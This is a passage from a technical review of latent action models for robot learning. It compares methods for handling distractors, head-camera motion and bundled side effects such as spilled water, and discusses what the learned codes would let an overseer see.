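A low leakage score can be just as misleading. AdaWorld scored 0.01 in the game Crafter, but its predictions got only 0.15 decibels worse when random codes replaced the right ones, because its forward model barely used the code. Ayalew and colleagues' own system penalises any code from which the later frame can be predicted without the earlier one. Its codes scored between 0.17 and 0.51, and random codes made its predictions 5.8 to 9.1 decibels worse. Without the penalty, the system had lower leakage scores in three of the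 four games, but random codes made its predictions only 2.5 to 4.3 decibels worse, so its predictions depended less on the code.

### Features that respond less to distractors

Lee and colleagues analyse three fixes from earlier work. The simplest is to replace pixels with features that barely respond to distractors. In their analysis, the average squared change that distractors cause equals the probability that the distractors change times the features' average squared response when they do. Existing footage fixes how often the curtain moves, but features that responded to it half as strongly would cut its variance from 4 to 1, the same as the hand's.

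Lee and colleagues used DINOv2, an image network whose features tend to follow objects more than texture or lighting. In their attention maps, a model using DINOv2 often attended mainly to the gripper and the objects it handled, while a model using pixels often attended to the background. DINOv2 should therefore help with clutter and changes of colour, but probably not much with passers-by, because its features are likely to follow them too.

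### One motion recorded under two conditions

A second repair uses two recordings of the same motion under different conditions. The code comes from one recording, and the forward model has to use it in the other:

paired loss = average of ‖o′ − forward(o, z̃)‖², where z̃ = inverse(õ, õ′)

The tildes mark frames from the other recording. Suppose the hand makes the same movement in both recordings while the curtain sways independently in each. A one-number code that records the hand predicts the hand perfectly in the other recording, so the only error left is the curtain's 4. A code that records the curtain doesn't help predict either movement there, so the error is 4 + 1 = 5. The code now records the hand because that leaves less error, even though the curtain still moves more.

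Developers usually add the paired loss to the ordinary one, which weakens the effect. At equal weights, a code that records the hand and one that records the curtain both have a total error of 8 in this example. If the curtain's variance were more than four times the hand's, the best one-number code would record the curtain again.

*MVP-LAM* applies the idea to synchronised cameras. A code from one camera's view must help predict the later frame in another's, so information about how the first camera moved helps little. The training data combined robot recordings with human activities filmed from several angles. With the paired loss, a linear probe predicted robot commands from the codes with a normalised error of 0.73. Without it, the error was above 0.9, barely better than guessing the average. Offsets of up to four frames between cameras made almost no difference.

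The codes also improved robot control. On four simulated tasks, a policy trained on them succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 39.6% for UniVLA, the system that MVP-LAM modifies. The lead over LAPA, another latent action method, was much smaller, since LAPA had a success rate of 57.3%.

An error of 0.73 is still poor for someone reading the codes. The probe in the opposite direction, from commands to codes, had an error of 0.79, so the command linearly explains only about a fifth of the variation in the code. Pairing cameras also can't filter out a curtain or passer-by visible to both, and it may filter out too much, because a spill visible to only one camera looks like a peculiarity of that view.

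### Targets that ignore appearance

The remaining repair makes the code predict something that stays the same when the distractors change. Recorded commands are the obvious choice. Where there are none, Lee and colleagues suggest optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moved. If W is the linear layer that predicts the target from the code, and z and z̃ are codes for the same motion with different distractors, then:

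average of ‖W(z − z̃)‖² ≤ 6 × average squared error in predicting the target + 3η

Here η is the largest squared change that distractors can cause in the target. When the target is easy to predict and η is small, the two codes must agree in everything that W uses, but they can differ in the rest. The bound covers the whole code only if the target has at least as many numbers as the code, so a seven-number command leaves much of a 32-number code unconstrained. Optical flow has enough numbers, but η is small only while the distractors keep still, because flow records a passer-by's movement even though it doesn't record the colour of their coat.

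### How well the repairs worked

Lee and colleagues trained LAPA's latent action model from scratch on real robot recordings, with and without each repair, and repeated the swap test. They also used a linear probe to predict how far the arm had moved.

| Training method | Normalised error for arm movement | Closeness to substitute's frame minus closeness to true frame |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.42 | +0.7 dB |
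| DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.4 dB |
| Paired recordings | 0.36 | −3.2 dB |
| Recorded commands as targets | 0.12 | −4.0 dB |

A positive number in the last column means the output looked more like the substitute. All three repairs made the output look more like the correct arm, and this result held across five training runs. Recorded commands gave by far the best probe score, as expected, because the training target and the probe's target are so similar. The DINOv2 result is perhaps more informative, because that model had neither labels nor paired recordings.

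Lee and colleagues conclude that the repaired models do not leak, but the results support a weaker claim, because an output can be closer to the correct arm and still contain traces of the other. For every model, repaired or not, the probe predicted the wrist's rotation and the gripper's opening and closing no better than guessing the average. At this scale, an overseer could tell roughly where the arm went but not whether it had let go of the cup.

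The repairs also helped in a simulated running task with drifting colours and camera angles. The normalised return, a measure of how well the trained policy ran, roughly tripled, from a very poor 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

*VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents future leakage by withholding the later frame from the network that produces the code. That network receives the current image and a written instruction, and the later frame serves only as a target for prediction. On a robot benchmark that varies lighting, camera angle, layout and other conditions, the resulting policy succeeded 79.5% of the time, against 69.6% for the best competing system.

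However, such a code is a forecast, so it is the same whether the robot goes on to place the cup safely or drops it. An overseer could use it to learn what the model predicted. To find out what happened, the overseer would need an inverse model that receives the later frame, and that model could leak information from that frame into the code.

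## A turned head and a pushed cup: camera motion in first-person video

Cameras worn on people's heads film hands and objects close up, from roughly where a robot's camera would be. But the picture shifts whenever the wearer's head moves. A cup moves right in the picture when the wearer pushes it right, but also when the wearer turns left without touching anything. In *EgoLAM*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to train a code that distinguishes these two causes. Ordinary training doesn't teach a code to separate them, because recording either change helps predict the next frame.

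A 5° turn of the head shifts a cup 60 cm away about as far across the picture as a 5 cm push does. The turn also shifts everything else in view, so it changes far more pixels, and under the linear model a short code should record it first. *WING* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies that model to a moving observer and shows that the best code retains camera motion whenever it contributes to the largest visible changes. A head-mounted camera moves nearly all the time, so training can only reduce how strongly the code responds to that motion.

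*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that small artificial camera shifts substantially changed the codes produced by the latent action model behind DreamDojo. The model produced a code well away from zero even when given two copies of the same frame.

### Why following the cup is not enough

One option is to predict objects instead of pixels. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) used a network that divides a picture into slots, each a list of numbers describing one object or region. They used a few labelled examples to pick the slots that best predicted the action, then trained LAPO on those. In simulated tasks with moving backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera, this raised the average score from 0.08 to 0.22. Training on clean video gave 0.35, so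 using slots recovered about half of the score lost to these distractors.

However, a slot for the cup includes the cup's position in the picture, which changes when the head turns. The code still has to record that change for the forward model to predict the slot. Keeping only the cup's slot could even make it harder to tell a turned head from a pushed cup, because the best evidence of a turn is that the table and the wall moved too. Ding and colleagues argue this from geometry and did not test the slot-based system. Klepach and colleagues' result doesn't show whether slots solve this problem, because their hardest test combined camera motion with backgrounds and colours that slots handle well. *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses masks to cut moving things out of the background in first-person video.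 The same objection applies there, because a mask around the cup doesn't show whether the person turned their head or pushed the cup.

### How EgoLAM separates the wrist from the head

EgoLAM uses recordings that come with measured head and hand positions. A wrist's position relative to the head also changes when only the head turns, so Ding and colleagues convert both measurements to the same coordinates. Let p be the wrist's position as measured from the earlier head pose, and p′ its later position as measured from the later head pose. If R and t are the head's rotation and displacement in between, then:

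wrist movement = Rp′ + t − p

Suppose a hand rests 40 cm straight ahead and the head turns 10° to the left. Measured from the new head pose, the hand is about 7 cm to the right. Applying R corrects for the turn, so the calculated wrist movement is zero. If the wearer also pushes the cup 5 cm during the turn, the formula gives 5 cm. Ding and colleagues treat the wrist's rotation the same way, which gives twelve numbers for the two hands.

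The inverse model turns each frame into eight slots and, for each hand, gathers features from the slots around it. It computes a code of 128 numbers from the change in these features. A small network then predicts the twelve wrist numbers from the code alone, and training adds its error to the loss. A code that omits a twist of the wrist therefore raises the loss, even if the forward model puts the cup in the right place.

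The measured head motion, n, goes directly to the forward model:

predicted slots = forward(earlier slots, z, n)

This removes the need to encode a turn, just as the linear model's code didn't need to include a predictable reach. But the code can still include the turn, so Ding and colleagues add two penalties. The first uses an adversary, a network trained to predict the head motion from the code, while the inverse model is trained to produce codes that make this prediction harder. For the second, they warp the later frame, for instance by shifting or rotating it, and penalise any resulting change in the code.

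After training, the inverse model needs only the two frames. It has no head-sensor data, so it must infer from the frames how much of a hand's apparent movement came from the head.

### Two diagnostics on eight models

Ding and colleagues trained eight models for the same number of steps on about 1,057 hours of video, mostly first-person recordings of people. Besides LAPA, CLAM and EgoLAM, the models included Moto, which represents motion as a series of tokens, and LAOM, which learns partly from action labels. Two more were versions of LAPA that predict features from the image networks DINOv2 and DINOv3. The eighth came from *GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which trains codes to predict a geometry network's motion estimates.

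The first diagnostic is a probe that predicts both wrists' movement and rotation from the code. The second measures how far a warp moves the code when nothing in the scene has happened:

warp response = median distance from z(o, o) to z(o, warped o) ÷ median distance from z(o, o) to z(o, o′)

The baseline is the code for two identical frames, z(o, o), because this code need not be zero. Dividing each number in the code by its usual spread first makes models with different scales comparable. A similar ratio measures the response to a lighting change. The table also gives accuracy at naming human actions on LARYBench, a benchmark from *LARY* (Nie, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

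| Model | Human actions named correctly | Hand-motion R² | Warp response | Lighting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAOM | 70.56% | 0.056 | 1.132 | 1.222 |
| CLAM | 53.76% | 0.117 | 1.558 | 0.829 |
| LAPA | 60.95% | 0.114 | 1.289 | 0.382 |
| Moto | 32.28% | 0.198 | 1.598 | 0.773 |
| LAPA-DINOv2 | 6.23% | −0.112 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| LAPA-DINOv3 | 20.43% | −0.107 | 1.003 | 0.999 |
| GeoLAM | 70.71% | 0.431 | 1.105 | 0.661 |
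| EgoLAM | 71.81% | 0.534 | 0.767 | 0.170 |

For every model except EgoLAM, warping a still picture changed the code at least as much as a typical real transition did, so an overseer who saw a large change in one of these codes could not conclude that a hand had moved. A warp changed EgoLAM's code about three quarters as much as real activity did, but EgoLAM had an advantage in this test because it was the only model trained on such warps. When Ding and colleagues trained it without them, its warp response rose to 1.128, while its hand-motion score hardly changed.

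The hand-motion scores also warrant some caution. The probe's test samples were new, but some came from videos that had been used to train the models. This may favour EgoLAM in particular, because its training included wrist measurements.

The ranking also depends on how well this training suited each design. Nie and colleagues' own LAPA-DINOv3 identified 64.19% of human actions correctly, against 20.43% for the retrained version, so the retrained model's poor results may be weak evidence about the design. Xie and colleagues trained GeoLAM on 19,860 hours of video and reported 74.19%, higher than EgoLAM's score here.

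### Naming an action without recording the movement

LAOM classified human actions almost as well as EgoLAM, but a probe could recover almost nothing about the wrists from LAOM's code. The results differ because the two tests require different information. LARYBench's human clips fall into categories such as picking up, placing and twisting. A cup rising from a table is enough to identify a lift, so the code doesn't need to record which hand lifted the cup, how far the hand moved, or whether the wrist tilted.

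A classifier can probably recognize many action categories from objects and hand positions alone. Nie and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DINOv3, which encodes one picture at a time and wasn't trained on actions. With DINOv3's features, the classifier identified 76.19% of human actions correctly, compared with 14.61% to 19.08% for three latent action models built for robots. This shows that good action recognition doesn't require a code for movement, but it doesn't prove that still pictures suffice, because the classifier received features from nine frames and could compare them.

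In the second part of LARYBench, a network predicts the path of a robot's hand from the code. Nie and colleagues describe the two parts as testing "what to do" and "how to do it". LAOM's average error on the second part was 0.450, better than GeoLAM's 0.539, so this test did not expose LAOM's weakness. The targets are absolute positions, and a picture of a robot arm shows roughly where its hand is, so a code could do fairly well by storing appearance.

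A monitor built on LAOM's codes might therefore report "lifting a cup" quite reliably but miss the tilt that spilled the water. Adding action labels doesn't guarantee that the codes record the movement either, since LAOM had kept its usual action-decoding objective.

### Real head turns

A warp distorts a single picture in two dimensions, whereas a real head turn reveals new parts of the room and usually also moves the camera sideways. Ding and colleagues therefore compared EgoLAM with LAPA on real turns. They looked for pairs of moments in the same video with nearly the same wrist movement, one during a small head turn (at most 5°) and the other during a large one (at least 15°).

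| | Mean wrist error, small turn | Mean wrist error, large turn |
|---|---|---|
| EgoLAM | 2.73 cm | 5.47 cm |
| LAPA | 2.83 cm | 9.63 cm |

A second set of videos gave similar results, with errors of 5.90 cm and 9.25 cm for large turns. EgoLAM had no consistent advantage in measuring the wrist's rotation.

The comparison is weaker than Ding and colleagues had planned. They wanted to match both wrists and the head's displacement, but no pairs met all the conditions, so they matched one wrist at a time, which gave 40 pairs from 16 recordings. The head also travelled further in the large-turn group, with a median of 6.4 cm against 1.3 cm. The result shows that EgoLAM loses less accuracy in scenes with large turns, but it can't isolate the effect of turning. It also doesn't show which part of EgoLAM helps, because LAPA had no wrist labels.

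The ablations, in which Ding and colleagues removed one part at a time, tell us more about that.

| Change to EgoLAM | Hand-motion R² | Warp response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.767 |
| Forward model does not receive head motion | 0.224 | 0.825 |
| No adversary | 0.466 | 0.842 |
| No training on warps | 0.532 | 1.128 |
| Fixed grid of image features instead of slots | 0.482 | 0.908 |

In a separate paired comparison, removing the wrist labels lowered the hand-motion score from 0.559 to 0.350. Withholding head motion from the forward model reduced the score even more, although the wrist labels were still there. This is probably because the forward model then has to get information about the head turn from the code, while the adversary penalises any code that contains it. Supplying head motion separately seems to let the code represent hand motion.

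### Better labels for robots

Ding and colleagues also used the codes to train policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Each policy first learned to predict the codes for 40 demonstrations of a task, then the real commands for the same demonstrations. With EgoLAM's codes, policies succeeded 81.4%, 77.3% and 79.4% of the time on three groups of ten tasks. Policies that learned only from the commands succeeded 59.3%, 41.1% and 51.6% of the time. With codes from the best other latent action model in each group, the rates were 74.3%, 65.9% and 68.7%.

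The camera in LIBERO views the robot from outside, so these gains don't come from better handling of head motion. They also don't closely follow the hand-motion scores. LAPA-DINOv3, which reached 68.7%, had a hand-motion R² below zero.

On two tasks, Ding and colleagues replaced the full 128-number code with the twelve wrist numbers predicted from it, and successes rose from 203 to 230 out of 300 trials. The other information in the code evidently hindered the policy more than it helped. An overseer might also prefer the twelve numbers, since each has a known physical meaning. But a system that uses only those numbers is close to a hand tracker, and training it requires hand measurements, which most web video lacks.

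### Using the pattern of motion instead of measurements

Turning the head moves the whole picture together, while pushing a cup moves one patch of it, so the two can be separated without measuring the head or the hands. GeoLAM uses a simple version of this idea, tracking many points and subtracting their median displacement from each. If most of the picture shifts by 40 pixels and the cup by 60, the cup's own motion is 20. The code has to predict this remainder, along with estimates of movement in depth and of how surfaces turned. In Xie and colleagues' tests, adding these targets reduced average error on LARYBench's robot tasks from 0.46 to 0.29. They list complex camera motion among the unsolved problems.

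WING-LAM, the latent action model in Liu and colleagues' system, goes further. It fits a single warp, W, to the movement of the background points, then undoes that warp for every point:

remaining motion = W⁻¹(later position) − earlier position

A teacher network learns two codes, one that predicts the warp and one that predicts the remaining motion near the hands. A student network then learns to produce only the second code, from the two frames alone.

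Liu and colleagues probed the codes for head motion on EgoDex, a collection of first-person videos with recorded head poses. The probe's R² was 0.70 for DreamDojo's codes and 0.00 for the student's. For the motion of hands and objects, the scores were 0.25 and 0.48. The hand-and-object comparison gives WING-LAM an advantage, because Liu and colleagues computed its target in much the same way as the student's training signal. The recorded head poses are a more independent test. LAPA's codes scored below zero for both kinds of motion, so they held little information about either.

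Wei and colleagues made CD-LAM by fine-tuning DreamDojo's latent action model. Their training cut the model's response to identical frames by more than 90% and its median response to artificial camera shifts by more than 80%. Yet the same probe recovered head motion with an R² of 0.71, no lower than before fine-tuning. This is possible because a probe can amplify a weak signal. EgoLAM's low warp response therefore can't establish that head motion is absent from its code.

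A single warp also corrects poorly for camera motion when objects are at different depths. Suppose the head moves 5 cm sideways, with a cup 50 cm away and a wall 3 m away. The cup shifts much further across the picture than the wall. A warp that matches the wall's shift leaves the cup appearing to have moved about 4 cm, though nobody touched it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in depth can introduce errors into their training signal.

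Replacing DreamDojo's codes with WING-LAM's cleaner ones raised a real robot's success rate from 71.3% to 72.5%, only one more success over 80 trials. This comparison kept the rest of the system unchanged and used no pretraining on first-person video.

### When the turn of the head matters

Treating head motion as a nuisance also discards useful information. Some methods suppress it, while others use it as a clue to what the wearer is attending to, according to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). *ActiveMimic* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and counts camera motion as part of the action, because people move their heads to find things and to see what their hands are doing.

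ActiveMimic estimates the movements of the camera and both wrists from ordinary video instead of learning a latent code. Like EgoLAM, it expresses these movements in shared coordinates. It then trains a policy to predict all three, using nine numbers for each. After further training on robot demonstrations, the policy controlled a robot with a movable head and waist. In one task, the robot picked up a bottle, looked up to find a gap on a shelf and put the bottle there. The policy succeeded in 90.1% of trials, compared with 82.7% for a version pretrained on wrist motion alone. In another task, where the robot had to turn its head to find a yogurt, the rates were 91.7% and 80.6%.

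These differences amount to six more successes in 81 trials and four more in 36. Lin and colleagues also report a larger difference, with the robot placing 24 of 27 bottles correctly with pretraining on human video and only 6 without. But that comparison also removes the wrist training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of camera motion. The estimated movements were also rough. More than a third of the wrist estimates failed the strictest accuracy check, even though it allowed position errors of up to 0.8 metres.

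Removing head motion makes it easier to tell from a code how a hand moved, but it can also remove evidence of why. A glance towards the sink just before the push may be the best clue in the video to the push's purpose, and EgoLAM's training is meant to remove it. Wrist labels bring the code closer to the command but not to the purpose, since EgoLAM's target is the same whether a push takes the cup to the sink or just clears a space. The glance wouldn't settle the purpose either, because people also look at things they are trying not to knock over.

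## Several things moving at once: how one code bundles their effects

A turning head shifts the whole picture in a recognisable pattern, but many scenes contain several smaller changes at once. When someone pushes a cup across a worktop, the hand and cup move, water spreads behind them, and a colleague may reach past. The latent action model has to fit all of this into one code. Researchers have tried dividing the code into parts, and filtering out everything except the agent (the person or robot whose action the code should describe). The filters work well against moving backgrounds, but they probably also discard the agent's effects on its surroundings.

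### How separate changes end up in one code

The forward model has to predict the whole frame, so a large enough code records the hand, the water and the colleague's arm together. A smaller code records only those that vary most, as the linear model showed.

Changes can also overlap in the picture. In the curtain example, the hand and the curtain changed different pixels, so the best one-number code recorded the curtain and nothing of the hand. Suppose instead that the other movement is the colleague's arm, which passes through some of the same pixels. Let h be the hand's movement and c the colleague's, independent of each other and each scaled to a variance of 1. The hand changes the picture along (1, 0) with a variance of 1, and the colleague changes it along (0.6, 0.8) with a variance of 4:

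visible change = h × (1, 0) + 2c × (0.6, 0.8)

This total varies most along the direction (0.70, 0.72), so the best one-number code measures each change along that direction:

code = 0.70h + 1.98c

The code has a variance of about 4.4, and the hand contributes 0.48 of it, or 11%. A probe for the hand's movement would have an R² of 0.11, up from zero without the overlap. But the code is ambiguous, because a value of 0.70 could mean that the hand moved one unit while the colleague kept still, or that the colleague moved about a third of a unit while the hand kept still. A two-number code would let a probe recover both movements.

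A longer code doesn't help when two consequences always occur together. Suppose every push in the training video spills water in proportion to its size, and the hand and the water change different pixels by equal amounts. All the changes then lie along a single line, so one number describes them perfectly and a second would add nothing. If someone later pushes an empty cup, the closest match on that line is a push half as large with a proportional spill, and the forward model predicts both, even though no water spilled. Separating the two reduces the training error only if the video includes pushes without spills.

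Klepach and colleagues ran into this problem with object slots. They expected their slot network to put a simulated robot's arm, its hammer and a ball into separate slots, but it put all three into one, even when there were more slots than objects. They attribute this to the demonstrations, in which little varied except the handled object's starting position. This provided little training signal for separating things that moved together.

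### Runners in front of a film

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how badly unrelated movement damages the codes. They used the Distracting Control Suite, in which four simulated bodies (a cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a humanoid) run, hop or walk while ordinary film plays behind them, the camera shakes and the bodies change colour. The team collected 5,000 runs for each body and made the distractions as strong as they could while a policy trained on all the true commands still matched the expert. If a policy trained with the codes did worse, the drop could therefore be attributed to the codes rather than to the difficulty of the pictures.

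Policies trained on plain LAPO's codes performed worse than policies that ignored the unlabelled video and learned only from the few runs with recorded commands. Removing LAPO's codebook greatly improved the codes on clean video but made almost no difference with distractors. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that a tight bottleneck can even favour the distractors, because the film may account for more of the change in the picture than the runner does.

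They then built LAOM, a modified version of LAPO. Its inverse model compares frames up to ten steps apart, and its forward model predicts learned features instead of pixels. Training also randomly shifts, rotates and tilts the frames. The code grew from 128 numbers to 8,192. Together these changes made the codes eight times better, as measured by a linear probe, and the longer code alone accounted for a factor of 2.5. This fits the linear model, in which a probe can pick out the runner if the code is long enough to hold both the film and the runner.

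The policies improved much less. Their performance at most doubled, which made them only slightly better than policies trained on the labelled runs alone. A policy has to predict the whole code, and when the code has 8,192 numbers, most of them have nothing to do with the command.

Using labels while training the codes helped more. Every method in the comparison already needed up to 128 labelled runs, about 2.5% of the data, to turn codes into commands at the end. When Nikulin and colleagues also used them earlier, in training, the average score rose to 0.44, where 1 is the score of a policy trained on every true command. Labels also made shorter codes practical. Cutting the code to 64 numbers reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them.

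The labels had limits. When the team trained the codes on three of the bodies and used labels only from the fourth, the policy was no better than one trained from scratch on those labels. A decoder could still reconstruct the background film from LAOM's internal picture features, with or without labels.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, later measured the bundling in the codes. They froze either the background's motion or the body's and recorded how much the code changed. The background accounted for 76% of the combined response in LAPO's codes and 40% in LAOM's. Training LAOM with 128,000 labels reduced the background's share only to 25%, so even a well-supervised code responded substantially to a film unrelated to the runner.

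### Reusable pieces of change

A video of two people working at the same bench is the same whichever person the code is meant to describe. Nam and colleagues conclude that no rule based on video alone can identify which visible changes are the action. Doing so requires outside information, such as command labels or an assumption built into the model. They therefore try to describe all the changes in reusable pieces, then use a small labelled set to connect those pieces to commands.

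Their method first reduces each frame to its edges and subtracts the earlier frame's edges from the later frame's. It divides the result into a 14 × 14 grid and matches each patch to an entry in a codebook of local changes, such as an edge shifting to the right. A decoder has to rebuild the edge changes from these entries, but it also receives the current frame, so the entries need to record less about the moving object's appearance. In a second stage, another network combines the entries with features of the current frame into a single code of 256 numbers. The best version trains this code to predict the later frame's DINOv2 features.

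The local pieces carried over to a new body fairly well. A codebook learned from the walker had a 49% higher reconstruction error on the cheetah, compared with 65% for a model that described each transition with a single code. The benefit to policies was uneven. With 32 labelled runs, the cheetah's average return was 43.8, compared with 13.6 for LAPO codes of the same length, but returns varied widely from run to run. The walker's return was 28.9, compared with 28.7 for the better of two LAPO versions. All of these are poor results, since a run in this suite can earn up to 1,000. More labels helped Nam and colleagues' codes much more than LAPO's. With 128 labelled runs, their best settings reached 60.7 on the cheetah and 39.0 on the walker, compared with 14.7 and 25.1 for LAPO.

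This is a sensible way to postpone the choice, but it doesn't avoid it. Nam and colleagues state that their entries need not correspond to real causes. Separating causes from one another using video might be possible under much stronger assumptions, such as that the causes vary independently once the current state is known. That assumption would fail if a push always spilled water. Nam and colleagues do not claim that their model meets such assumptions.

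### A separate code for each thing

FLAM, which Nam and colleagues used for comparison, divides a scene into a fixed number of factors, infers a code for each, and predicts each factor's next state separately. On the cheetah, it scored 40.5 with four factors, close to Nam and colleagues' own result, and 26.3 with eight. The scores vary too much between runs to show that four is better, but researchers must choose the number before training, even though the number of moving things in a scene such as a kitchen can vary.

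If FLAM gave the spilled water its own factor, a reader could in principle see the spill without separating it from the hand. The water's code still wouldn't record that the hand caused the spill, since a dripping tap could produce the same wet patch and the same code.

*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a single code into four groups, each with its own bottleneck and a soft mask that controls which part of the picture it can influence. Training penalises groups for pointing in similar directions and reserves one group for slowly changing appearance. Altering one group had an average effect of 0.05 on the others, compared with 0.22 when the groups shared a bottleneck. Other latent action models scored between 0.24 and 0.35, but that comparison is less informative because their codes have no groups and Yang and colleagues simply cut them in half.

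The separate groups in GDLAM's code may not correspond to separate causes. To test whether the code isolates meaningful factors, the paper used seven measurements of the robot's own motion, six for its hand and one for its gripper. A code could do well on these tests while putting the arm and the spilled water in the same group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may not match human concepts.

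### Codes that add up over time

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI*, impose a different kind of structure. If i, j and k are three frames from the same clip, then their model, AC-LAM, should satisfy:

code(i to k) = code(i to j) + code(j to k)

Moving right and then up should have the same code as moving diagonally. AC-LAM trains for this by adding the codes for the two shorter moves and having the forward model predict frame k from frame i and the sum.

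The rule works against future leakage. Suppose each code contains a description of its later frame as well as the motion. The left side then contains a description of frame k, while the right side contains descriptions of frames j and k. The sides can match only if the description of frame j is zero. A fixed description of the room also prevents a match, because it appears once on the left and twice on the right.

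But the rule doesn't separate things that move at the same time. The colleague's arm movement from i to k is also the sum of its movements from i to j and from j to k. If h and c both add up over time, so does 0.70h + 1.98c, so the blended code from the overlap example satisfies the rule exactly. A growing wet patch can also satisfy it, at least roughly. AC-LAM therefore probably removes copied scenery but leaves distractors and side effects in the code.

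The additive codes did help a real robot arm pick up objects. Policies trained with AC-LAM succeeded 60% of the time, against 40% for the best competing latent action model. With unfamiliar objects on the table, the rates were 53.3% and 26.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials per condition.

The rule holds only approximately, because large rotations don't add. Wei and colleagues therefore limited each set of frames to three seconds for robots and two for people, and removed robot examples with large rotations. They also used the robot's recorded state in training, so the codes don't come from video alone. On LIBERO, whose simulated tasks were not in the training data, the code for two identical frames was 1.3 times as large as the average code for a real transition, whereas exact additivity would make it zero. This is hard to reconcile with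 AC-LAM's good scores on the other additivity tests there, but it suggests that a large code doesn't always mean a large movement.

### Keeping only the agent

The other approach is to tell the model where to look. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, do this with a mask that marks the agent's pixels in the later frame. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation network, follows it through the clip. Their method, MaskLAM, then counts only the prediction errors inside the mask:

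masked loss = squared error over the agent's pixels ÷ number of agent pixels

With the mask, encoding the film behind a runner no longer reduces the loss, however much the film moves. In the curtain example, a one-number code that records the hand gives a masked loss of 0, while one that records the curtain gives a loss of 1. The mask reverses the original result without any command labels.

The experiments support this. On a version of the Distracting Control Suite with only four background films, MaskLAM reduced the probe's normalised error from LAPO's 0.51 to 0.23 and raised the policy's return from 8% to 36% of the expert's, though LAOM with labels reached 57%. On simulated robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, the success rate rose from 64% to 83% of the expert's. The masks did not have to be precise. When Fechner and colleagues shrank or expanded them by up to three pixels, the probe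 error stayed below that of every other method they tested that trained its codes without labels.

The advantage was smaller on real robot recordings. Xie and colleagues, who measured the background's share, added MaskLAM's masks to an existing latent action model and tested it on six datasets. The masks improved the continuous codes on five datasets, though mostly by small amounts, and codes from a codebook on only one. This may be because many robot recordings have fairly still backgrounds, which leave less for a mask to remove.

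### The filter treats a spill as background

A mask can exclude both a moving film and spilled water, even though they have different causes. Fechner and colleagues start from a framework that separates the part of a scene that the agent's actions influence from the part that changes independently of them. Spilled water belongs to the first part, because the agent's push caused it. MaskLAM then replaces this causal division with a spatial one. It treats the agent's pixels as everything the agent controls and all other pixels as background, which wrongly puts the spilled water in the background.

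Fechner and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They leave the input frames unmasked because a cup or a tool can respond to the action and still fall outside the mask. The inverse model therefore receives the cup's pixels, but training favours encoding information about the cup only if this helps to predict the agent's own pixels.

Suppose the amount of water spilled depends on how full the cup is and not on how hard the hand pushes it. The hand's effect has a variance of 1, the water's has a variance of 4, and they change different pixels. Without a mask, a one-number code records the water, but with a mask around the hand, it records the hand. The numbers are the same as in the curtain example because the calculation does not use the fact that the hand caused the spill. A mask that excludes the curtain because it is outside the hand region therefore excludes the water too.

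The code could still record some side effects. Water that wets the sleeve changes pixels inside the mask, and a heavy cup that topples onto the hand may change how the hand moves. A long code may also have room for things that training doesn't reward, just as nothing in the linear model kept predictable actions out of the code entirely. Xie and colleagues found that the background still accounted for 19% of the response in MaskLAM's codes. If traces of a background film remain, traces of a spill may too, but an overseer could not rely on them.

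MaskLAM's good results on the robot-arm tasks, where success depends on moving objects, are compatible with this argument. A policy can succeed by copying the arm's movements, even if the code doesn't record what the arm knocked over. Some masks may also have included the object the robot was supposed to move, since Fechner and colleagues list handled objects with the arm and gripper when they describe the agent in these tasks. Such a mask would preserve the intended effect but would still leave out a glass standing nearby.

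The Distracting Control Suite can't settle the matter either. Its bodies run, hop and walk without spilling or toppling anything, so almost everything outside the body is a distractor, and a filter that discards side effects loses nothing here.

### Other ways to lose the water

Choosing object slots can have the same result. Klepach and colleagues choose slots once for the whole dataset, keeping those that best predict the command and discarding the rest. On four robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, this raised the average success score from 0.31 to 0.48, compared with 0.65 on clean video. A glass that stands still in nearly every clip predicts the command poorly, so its slot would probably be discarded. If the arm then knocked the glass over once, the code would not record it. The hammer stayed in the code partly because it always moved with the arm. The selection therefore seems likely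 to keep routine consequences, bundled with the action, and to lose the rare accidents an overseer would most want to know about.

Xie and colleagues propose Agent-State LAM, which compares frames over time instead of using masks. It compresses each frame into a short description of the agent's state and trains that description to distinguish the frame from others nearby in the same video. An arm's pose changes from frame to frame, so it identifies a frame well, unlike scenery that stays in view. In one of their examples, a moving robot arm uncovers a pepper, and the training discounts the pepper because it also appears in later frames.

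A settled puddle would be just as poor a clue. If it looked the same in the frame to be identified and in three of its neighbours, a description that recorded only the puddle could do no better than guess among the four. Water that is still spreading changes from moment to moment, so it might stay in the description briefly. This filter was the most effective of those that Xie and colleagues compared, with the background accounting for only 9% of the code's response. Its codes also gave lower probe errors than the unmodified model's on all six real-robot datasets. Its success in filtering out lasting, non-agent change makes it more likely to remove a puddle too.

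Training on paired recordings can also filter out side effects. If someone performs the same push twice and water spills only once, the spill doesn't help predict the other recording, so training discourages the code from including it. When the pair comes from synchronised cameras, as in *MVP-LAM*, training may filter out a spill only if one camera misses it.

The table compares how the methods would probably treat water that spills in full view. The last column is inference from how each method trains its codes, because the experiments described here measured the motion of bodies and robots, not side effects.

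| Method | What the code has to help predict | Likely fate of the spilled water |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | The whole later frame | Recorded if the change is large enough |
| LAOM with labels | Features of the whole frame, and the command | Probably recorded in a long code, less reliably in a short one |
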